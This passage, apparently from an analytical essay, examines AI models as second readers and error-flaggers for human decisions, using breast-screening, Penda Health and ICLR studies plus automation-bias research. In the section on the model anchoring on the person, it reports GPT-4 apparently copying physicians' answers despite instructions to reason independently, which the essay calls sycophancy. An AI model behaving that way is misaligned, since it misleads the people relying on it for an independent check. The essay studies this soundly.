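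If everyone in an office starts from the same model's answer, their mistakes will become more alike, and a colleague's second look will find fewer of them. In Chen's data, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers beat the AI in the session where they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's (73.3% versus 69.3%), but not in the session where they saw the AI's answer first (75% versus 76%). The sessions used partly different scans, so this is only suggestive. But Fogliato's radiologists also agreed with each other more when they had seen the AI's answer first.

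### The model anchors on the person

For the same reason, the model's view has to be independent of the caseworker's. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, which were in the same message. After reading the transcripts, they suspected that it had not done so.

To check, they drew 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and compared the model's supposedly independent analysis with diagnoses that physicians had made without AI. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample is small and covers only two vignettes, and the comparison was not part of the original plan, but the increase for diagnoses, from 1 to 14 cases out of 29, is hard to attribute to chance.

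The paper links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This is a serious problem when the model is a second reader, because if a caseworker pastes in the file with a wrong refusal, the model may agree partly because it has copied her answer.

A second reader must therefore not see the first answer. The trial shows that telling the model to ignore the answer is not enough, and the same model also left out the promised comparison of views in 10% of the second-opinion cases. The software has to withhold the answer, and should send the model the file and the rules in a fresh session, store its output, and only then bring the two views together. Someone also has to check the file for traces of the first answer, such as a half-written refusal letter, a note to a supervisor,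 or a status field that says "refusal proposed".

Newer models may agree less readily than a version of GPT-4 customised in late 2024. But withholding the answer from the model takes almost no effort, so an office gains little by relying on this difference instead.

### Blind reading, comparison and arbitration

Breast screening has used two independent readers for decades and offers a complete procedure to copy. In the UK, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, one or more other readers settle the case, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. However, the AI systems in the screening studies analyse images, so their accuracy is not evidence of how well a language model would read a benefits file.

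In the care-allowance office, it would run as follows:

1. The caseworker reads the file with no model output on her screen. She records the outcome, the date on which daily help began, and the page that supports it, and can no longer change them.
2. The model receives the file and the rules, without her answer, and produces the same three items.
3. The software compares them. Two refusals that rest on different dates count as a disagreement.
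4. If everything matches, the decision goes out. If not, a second caseworker reads the file, then both sets of reasons, and decides.

Most office versions of a "second opinion" lack the fourth step, so the disagreement goes back to the person who has just committed herself.

Keeping the two readings separate also matters when both readers are human. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers who could see the marks of a first reader, either an AI or a colleague. The first readers' mistakes included 394 false alarms and 52 missed cancers. The second readers cleared about half of the false alarms, but missed 32 of the 52 cancers again. They could go straight to a false alarm because it was marked, but had no mark to direct them to a missed cancer. Some of the 32 may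 also have been too faint for anyone to see, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison group of second readers who worked without seeing the marks.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, sorts the roles that screening programmes have tried for AI into three types: an independent second reader, triage that decides how many people will read a case, and marks on the image that a human reader may use or ignore. The human and the AI form their views separately only when the AI is an independent second reader.

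The largest randomised trial, MASAI, used the other two. In this Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, an AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Specificity, the share of healthy women who were not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

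The main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this outcome and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is strong evidence for using AI to triage scans and show radiologists its marks, in a task where the software is good. The trial did not test blind second reading, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks.

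### How arbitration can lose the benefit

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google AI as the second reader on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They compared a version that kept both original human readers' decisions with one in which the AI replaced the second reader. Pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in the clinic, knowing whether each one involved the AI.

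After arbitration, the two versions performed about equally. The human readers alone found 48.0% of cancers, and the version with AI found 49.2%. Both percentages look low because they are out of all cancers diagnosed in the 39 months after the mammogram, some of which may not have been visible at the time. Specificity was 96.5% for the human readers alone and 96.8% with AI.

Before arbitration, however, at least one reader had picked up 32.4% of the later interval cancers in the version with AI, compared with 15.4% in the version with two humans. Arbitration cut these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended a recall.

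The arbitrators had good reasons to be sceptical. They also overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it recommended recalling a healthy woman, and most of the women whose cases they reviewed were healthy. In many of the 93 cases, the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast or had added false marks beside the right one. It did not compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could see, and it gave no reasons. When it marked something real that they could not see, they had little basis for accepting its mark.

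A language model could do better at this stage because it can point to evidence that a person can check. An arbitrator can check "The nurse's note on page 31 says January" in a minute, but may have no way to check a box around a patch of grey tissue until the cancer grows. These studies did not test whether this makes arbitrators more accurate, and a model can also cite a page persuasively for something the page does not establish. The office should at least require a page reference for every fact on which the two readings differ.

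It is less clear whether the arbitrator should know which reading came from the model. Sossavi's second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read first (19.1% versus 13.6%). When first readings were equally right or wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Hiding the source could protect good advice from prejudice, but it could also remove a useful warning. An arbitrator who reads the file before seeing either answer depends less on knowing the source.

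Arbitration also takes a lot of time. In Warren's study, the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that had arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. Assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, the researchers still estimate a 40% saving in reading time.

That saving exists only because two people already read every mammogram. In an office where one caseworker reads each file, a model as second reader replaces nobody, and every disagreement adds work. The office would be using more staff time to gain accuracy, and would need to know roughly how often the caseworker and the model will disagree before adopting this arrangement.

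One way to limit the downside is to let the model replace the second reader only when it agrees with the first. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a version in which a second human reads the case whenever the AI and the first human disagree. In a stricter version, the AI replaces the second human only when it and the first reader both find that no recall is needed. Another option is to keep both human readers and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and the cases the AI rated most suspicious went to their consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

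### When both readers make the same mistake

Comparing two readers' decisions reveals only the mistakes they do not share. Suppose a caseworker decides 200 applications and gets 20 wrong, and the model also gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about two files. The other 36 mistakes produce disagreements, and a perfect arbitrator would correct them all. If half of the model's mistakes fall on the same files as the caseworker's, ten wrong decisions go undetected and only 20 disagreements appear. The office then sees fewer signs of a problem even though it is missing more mistakes.

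In Warren's study, 34.6% of the women with cancer were recalled by neither reader when the AI was second, compared with 44.3% when both readers were human. The AI and the human shared fewer misses than two humans did, which is the best argument for using an AI as the second reader. But the AI and the human still both missed about a third of the cancers, and arbitration could not recover those.

Shared mistakes often come from the file, as when the caseworker and the model both stop at the doctor's letter. They can also come from a common source outside it, such as office guidance that misstates the six-month rule. Using a different model as second reader would not help in either case. Asking the same caseworker to look again would not help either, since she has just taken the model's agreement as confirmation that she was right.

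Comparing evidence as well as conclusions would catch some of them. If the model must list every statement in the file about when help began, its list may include both January and May even if it concludes that the answer is May. The software can then stop the case because the caseworker recorded only one date. This works only if the model reads the whole file, and it will also stop some cases where the second date is irrelevant.

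The office can also decide which agreements close a case. Warren's second centre sent every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers wanted it, which gave the centre a chance to catch false alarms the readers shared. Nobody looked again at mammograms both readers had passed. A benefits office that worries most about wrong refusals could let agreement settle awards but send every agreed refusal to another caseworker, who would read the file before seeing either answer.

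Screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed, because the cancers grow and someone diagnoses them, but a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim unless the applicant appeals.

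## The model speaks only when it sees a problem

A model that only flags problems takes less of the staff's time than a second reader, because most files get no flag. The best-studied example is AI Consult, which Penda Health built into the patient records software at its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship and often work without a specialist to ask.

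### From a button to a background check

In Penda's first version, from February 2024, the officer clicked a button during a visit, chose a type of feedback and read the reply. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) reports that one option returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and gaps in the examination. Officers used the button in only about 60% of visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this to the need to ask for help and interrupt the conversation with the patient. An officer who is confident in a wrong diagnosis also has little reason to press the button.

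When officers did ask, they often did not change their notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from this period. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. The physicians also found harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. An earlier audit by Penda's own staff had found nothing unsafe in 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the staff should have found about eight, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

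The second version, from January 2025, has no button and sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer fills in and leaves a key field, such as the main complaint, diagnosis or medication. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a ringing bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

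*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to get the timing right. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. A benefits office would have the same problem if the check ran after the caseworker had phoned the applicant. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of whatever the officer was still typing, which could produce another red alert. Replies also arrived too late to be useful when many officers used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

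### Choosing the threshold

Someone also has to decide how serious a problem must be before the model interrupts. Penda set this threshold in the model's instructions, with examples of notes that deserved each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because later decisions depend on them. At first, gaps in the patient's history often triggered one too. Fixing all these gaps would have required officers to write much fuller notes than was normal at Penda, so the team relaxed the rule. This made the tool easier to work with, but it no longer flagged some genuine omissions.

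The reason for accepting this is alert fatigue. People who receive too many unhelpful warnings begin to ignore all of them, and Korom and colleagues write that officers may start ignoring alerts soon after the threshold drops too low. Some irritations remained after testing. For example, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

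### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

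Officers with the tool made one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, by the raters' standard, officers without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. The standard was evidently strict, and when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

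In February, when officers had the tool and some training but no coaching, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either could have been due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could do this for both groups because the software also checked the other officers' notes without showing them the results. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who saw the alerts were fixing hardly more of the problems than officers who did not.

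Penda then appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so officers were apparently learning to avoid the problems. Comparing officers by their unresolved alerts could also teach them to write whatever turns the light green, but the blind ratings improved too, which suggests that they weren't only doing that. Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

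### No clear change for patients

The randomised trial began four days after that rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, death and returning with unresolved symptoms.

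Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw rate of treatment failure was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups saw patients at different clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI Consult officers worked, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

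The records improved with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

These results are compatible with those of the earlier study. Errors in the notes were common and treatment failures were rare, presumably because most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the officer writes down. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen by 16%, as diagnostic errors did in the earlier study, there would have been about 15 fewer among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI Consult group. A reduction of that size lies well inside the trial's confidence interval, and the trial could not have distinguished it from chance. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen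 says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The model reads only what the officer types, and the physicians who rated the visits read the same text. An officer who always asked about allergies but only now writes down the answer would get a better rating without treating anyone differently. In the earlier study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and history-taking errors fell the most (32%). The trial also found no difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether officers started treatment for high blood pressure, although some of these groups were small.

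Some alerts did change care. In one case that OpenAI describes, the officer diagnosed only tonsillitis although a blood test showed anaemia, and added anaemia to the diagnosis after the model pointed it out. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the trial is too small to show how much each contributes.

Two features of the trial may also have hidden some benefit. Officers had no extra incentive to use the tool, whereas the earlier gains had depended on coaching. And because the trial came soon after the earlier study, in the same network, some officers in the comparison group may have already spent eleven weeks learning from the alerts.

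### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 of the model's red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%. It considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral.

The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. It faulted 716 choices, and in at least 484 of these the officer had followed some or all of the advice, since officers ignored it completely in only 232 cases. Perhaps the officers often made the easiest change, such as adding a line to the notes, and skipped the rest. They may also have had reasons that the records did not show, for example that the clinic didn't stock the drug.

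A mandatory window therefore gets people to click and often to respond in part. It is less effective at getting them to weigh the advice properly, even when the advice is good.

Sound advice is also not always useful. Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, told NPR that the recommendations helped her about half the time, though they were seldom wrong. The panel judged the quality of the advice, not whether the officer had made a mistake that needed correcting.

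### Why careful staff see more false alarms

How often a flag points to a real mistake depends on the person as well as the model. Let *h* be the share of the person's decisions that are wrong, *t* the share of those errors that the model flags, and *u* the share of correct decisions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

*th* / (*th* + *u*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose the model in the care-allowance office flags 70% of errors and 10% of correct decisions. A new caseworker who gets 15% of her cases wrong makes 150 errors in 1,000 decisions. The model flags 105 of them, along with 85 of her 850 correct decisions, so 55% of the flags are right. An experienced colleague who gets 2% wrong makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. The model flags 14 of them, along with 98 of the 980 correct decisions, so only 12.5% of the flags are right.

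The experienced caseworker gets seven false alarms for every useful flag from the same software. If each flag takes five minutes to check, she spends 40 minutes for every error she finds. She will probably start dismissing flags after a glance. This is fairly reasonable given how rarely they have helped her, although it will look like complacency to an observer. But she will also dismiss some of the 14 flags that matter.

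Conditions at Penda were unusually favourable. With the same *t* and *u*, an error rate of 35% would make 79% of flags correct. An office whose staff rarely make mistakes is unlikely to get alerts as useful as Penda's, even with a better model. The share of flags that are false will also rise if staff learn from the alerts and make fewer errors.

Raising the threshold usually reduces false flags but also makes the model miss more errors. For half of the experienced caseworker's flags to be right while the model still catches 70% of her errors, it could flag only about 1.4% of her correct decisions, instead of 10%. If a stricter threshold led it to flag 1% of her correct decisions but only 50% of her errors, about half of the flags would be right, and she would get no warning about half of her errors. The office could also set different thresholds for different staff or, as Penda did with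 its colours, interrupt only for the most serious problems and let people open the rest when they choose.

### Feedback on peer reviews

The largest trial outside medicine took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference whose volunteer reviewers assess thousands of papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for language models to check. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the models checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Two models each drafted comments, a third merged them, and a fourth removed petty or unclear ones to avoid annoying the reviewer. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the remaining comments.

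Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Reviewers acted on only 17.7% of all the comments, even after a step designed to remove quibbles. Two researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The comparison covered only reviewers who had acted on most of their comments, so it doesn't show how much the average review improved.

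The models commented on 84% of the reviews the researchers selected, which makes the system more like a writing coach than an alarm. The threshold for commenting on a factual misunderstanding was much higher, because a model had to quote the passage in the paper that proved the reviewer wrong, and it seldom did. This requirement presumably prevented many false accusations, but it also meant that most of the feedback was about how reviewers phrased their criticism and little was about whether the criticism was correct.

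The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be chance. As at Penda, the written work improved without a clear effect on outcomes. But the acceptance rate is a poor test of whether the feedback improved decisions, since the conference could choose better papers while accepting the same number.

### How silence comes to look like approval

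At ICLR, 2,692 selected reviews received no comments because the models found nothing to improve, and another 829 received none because the comments failed automated quality tests. Reviewers in the control group also received none. A reviewer who received no comments had no obvious way to tell why, and might have concluded that her review was fine.

AI Consult makes the reassurance explicit. Penda added the green tick because officers who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was on its way. Njeri compares the tool to a superior who says "you're doing okay". Korom and colleagues report how often the physicians found errors in visits that ended with each colour, including visits where the officer could not see it:

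| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Green visits were clearly better than red ones, so the colour is informative. But by the raters' strict standard, a third of the visits with a green light for treatment still contained a treatment error. The colour did not predict errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whichever colour appeared.

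The classic evidence on what silence does to people comes from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 readers a set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. They had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software. The table shows how often readers correctly recommended further tests for women with cancer:

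| What the software had done | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers who relied on it were less than half as likely to act as those who did not. They made these omission errors even though the instructions told them to examine the films before looking at the marks. The gap remained large after the researchers removed six cancers that may have been impossible to see, with rates of 33% for readers who relied on the software and 54% for those who did not.

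The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with the software did somewhat worse even on cancers it had marked. Part of the gap may therefore reflect who was in each group. The cases were also unrepresentative. The readers had previously used the software on sets where it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

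Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks could mislead a reader in two ways. She may stop searching early, or she may notice something ambiguous and decide it must be harmless because the software did not mark it. The second is harder to prevent, since telling her to look more carefully won't help if she has already seen the problem. In the care-allowance office, she would have read the nurse's note about January and, when no message appeared, assumed the nurse had made a mistake.

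Programmers behave similarly when a model has already commented on some of the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The model's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched as well as they did alone and added the model's findings, they would have found roughly 70%, assuming that the developers and the model missed faults independently.

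Developers who started from the model's review stayed close to the lines it had commented on. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The issues the model added were mostly minor, and it missed some serious faults, including one that made a program convert hexadecimal numbers with the wrong base. These developers saved no time either, because they had to check each of the model's comments against the code.

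In this experiment the model's comments were on the screen from the start, so they served as a first opinion as well as a set of flags. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the comments only after the reviewer has submitted her own. AI Consult is similar in that it waits until the officer has finished a field, but an officer who knows that a check is coming may still search less thoroughly.

It is reasonable to rely somewhat on the model's silence. With the figures for the new caseworker, 15% of all her decisions are wrong but only 5.6% of the unflagged ones, so silence is evidence that she got the decision right. Problems start when a caseworker relies on the check while she is still making the decision. If the experienced caseworker keeps her error rate at 2% and corrects every error the model flags, 0.6% of her decisions go out wrong. If she reads less closely because the model will check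 her work, and her error rate before the check rises above 6.7%, more wrong decisions go out than if the office had never bought the tool.

To notice this, the office would have to measure how accurate she is before the check runs and compare that with how accurate she was without the tool. Counting flags wouldn't reveal the problem, because more of them would be right as she made more mistakes, and the tool would seem useful.

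Changing the wording of the signal might reduce the temptation. Staff need to know that the check has finished, but a tick that means "no concerns" implies more than that. The screen could instead list what the model compared, such as "start date checked against the doctor's letter". None of these studies tested such a message. In the case of the man whose daughter dresses him, the caseworker could at least see from the list that the model had not checked the date against the nurse's report.

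## Why reviewers accept wrong advice and what reduces it

Most physicians in Biro's study missed the errors in drafted replies, and many readers in Alberdi's missed cancers that the software had not marked. The usual explanation, which predates language models, is inattention.

### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. When the workload was high, the manual tasks drew attention away from the automated one. People have little reason to check a system that seldom fails, and each time they don't check and nothing goes wrong, the habit of not checking gets stronger. The review treats this complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. Both occur in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone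 doesn't cure complacency.

A caseworker in the care-allowance office has to check drafts while also answering the phone and handling the rest of the queue. Suppose that checking a draft against the file takes time and effort worth *k*, that a share *e* of drafts are wrong, that a check finds a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that a wrong decision does harm worth *L*. Checking is worthwhile when *e* × *c* × *L* is larger than *k*. If the model improves and *e* falls from 10% to 2%, the expected benefit of each check falls to a fifth, although a wrong refusal hurts the applicant as much as before. The caseworker also does all the work of checking, while most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone else. She may therefore stop checking long before the office would want her to, even if she isn't lazy and has no special faith in computers.

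A reviewer's attention can also fail after she has opened the file. If she has just read a letter that says May, she will look for May, find it in the doctor's letter, and skim the nurse's sentence about January.

### What a fluent reason adds

A language model gives reasons with its answer, so a reviewer can judge whether the argument makes sense without opening the file. The refusal letter, for example, makes sense if the man has needed help only since May, but the reviewer has to open the file to check whether that is true.

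AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues (2026) in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's suggestions and rationales. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lining of the lung for a different cancer and gave a persuasive rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

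Suppose, for example, that readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Applied once, these ratios imply that a better rationale would cut the first figure to about 25% and raise the second to about 42%. That would reduce total errors only if the model was right more than about 72% of the time. Of the study's two models, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%, so a better-written rationale from it would have increased total errors.

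Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), and so were readers who felt more confident (0.80). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research with a similar result, in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking while laypeople tended to adopt it as their own. The physicians' advantage shrank when they saw the explanation before forming a view.

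Experts did no better in experiments by Viñas and colleagues, reported by Digital Health Insights. An AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment, and doctors judged from the results whether the treatment worked. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors still judged it effective. Laypeople had made much the same mistake in an earlier study. Perhaps expertise protects people mainly when they already know something that contradicts the advice. A radiologist knows from medical training what a tumour looks like, but that training may be less help in noticing that a set of labels doesn't match the outcomes. Similarly, a caseworker who knows the six-month rule by heart will notice if the model misstates it, but she can't know from the rule what is on page 31.

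### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested whether training prevents physicians from accepting wrong advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

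Three graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

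These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the treatment group's cases had none. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the treatment group must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed cases, 23 points lower than the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably even larger.

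In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would make physicians do worse. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter will also do worse than one who reads the right diagnosis. If so, the trial shows that bad advice is harmful but provides little evidence of a bias towards machines.

Settling this would take a group of physicians who received the same planted errors, in the same words, but believed that a colleague had written them. Because people may also respond differently to good advice from the two sources, a further group should get the correct advice under the colleague's name. The part of the effect that belongs to AI is then

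(*A*<sub>right</sub> − *A*<sub>wrong</sub>) − (*H*<sub>right</sub> − *H*<sub>wrong</sub>),

where *A* is the average score with advice labelled as AI and *H* the average score with the same advice labelled as human. If wrong advice costs 12 points under either label, the result is zero and the objection holds.

The trial also had no group that worked without advice. Everett's physicians averaged 75% on different cases before they saw the model's answers, so a score of 73% may be close to what Qazi's physicians would have scored without advice. If so, some of the gap between the groups reflects help the treatment group did not receive rather than harm from the errors.

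Reviewers may accept wrong advice because they trust machines too much, or because they accept any plausible answer that arrives ready-made. The cause matters less to someone who receives a wrong refusal letter, but it affects the choice of remedy. If reviewers trust machines too much, an office could teach them to be warier of machines. That lesson won't help much if they accept any plausible ready-made answer, and the office would do better to change what they have to do before they can approve one.

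### The same advice under two labels

Some experiments vary whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say*, giving physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. They found that inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse regardless of its supposed source. This fits the objection, as do the three Dutch experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson report, in which people followed algorithms no more readily than human experts.

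A much larger experiment did find an effect of the label, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

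| Score under review | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points from the fair score | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The teachers corrected harsh scores less when they thought an AI had assigned the scores. The raw averages differ by about 14%, and adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location raises this to the 22% the paper reports. For lenient scores, the difference could be due to chance.

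The teachers corrected too little under both labels, which is more striking than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points from the fair score. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, and had the answer key in front of them, their marks were off by an average of almost 1.5 points for harsh scores and nearly 2 points for lenient ones. Some may have had their own ideas about what the work deserved, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The AI label made the failure somewhat worse when the score was harsh, but most of it had nothing to do with AI, which supports Zwaan and her colleagues.

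It is unclear why strictness matters. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, though the gap was smaller when it was strict. They also gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. If caseworkers react in the same way, they will correct a model's wrong refusals less often than a colleague's, but its wrong awards about as often. That would be bad for a benefits office, because wrong refusals leave people without care.

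The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, or felt confident with technology. The estimates for different groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that these teachers defer more than others. It is better evidence against assuming that they defer less, as an office might when it picks its most technically minded staff as reviewers.

### Radiologists who stopped objecting

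The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for five years after a hospital system began introducing software that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software found a clot, an orange alert appeared with a preview of the suspicious area. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

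In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the software found nothing, they diagnosed a clot anyway in 2–3% of cases, and that rate hardly changed.

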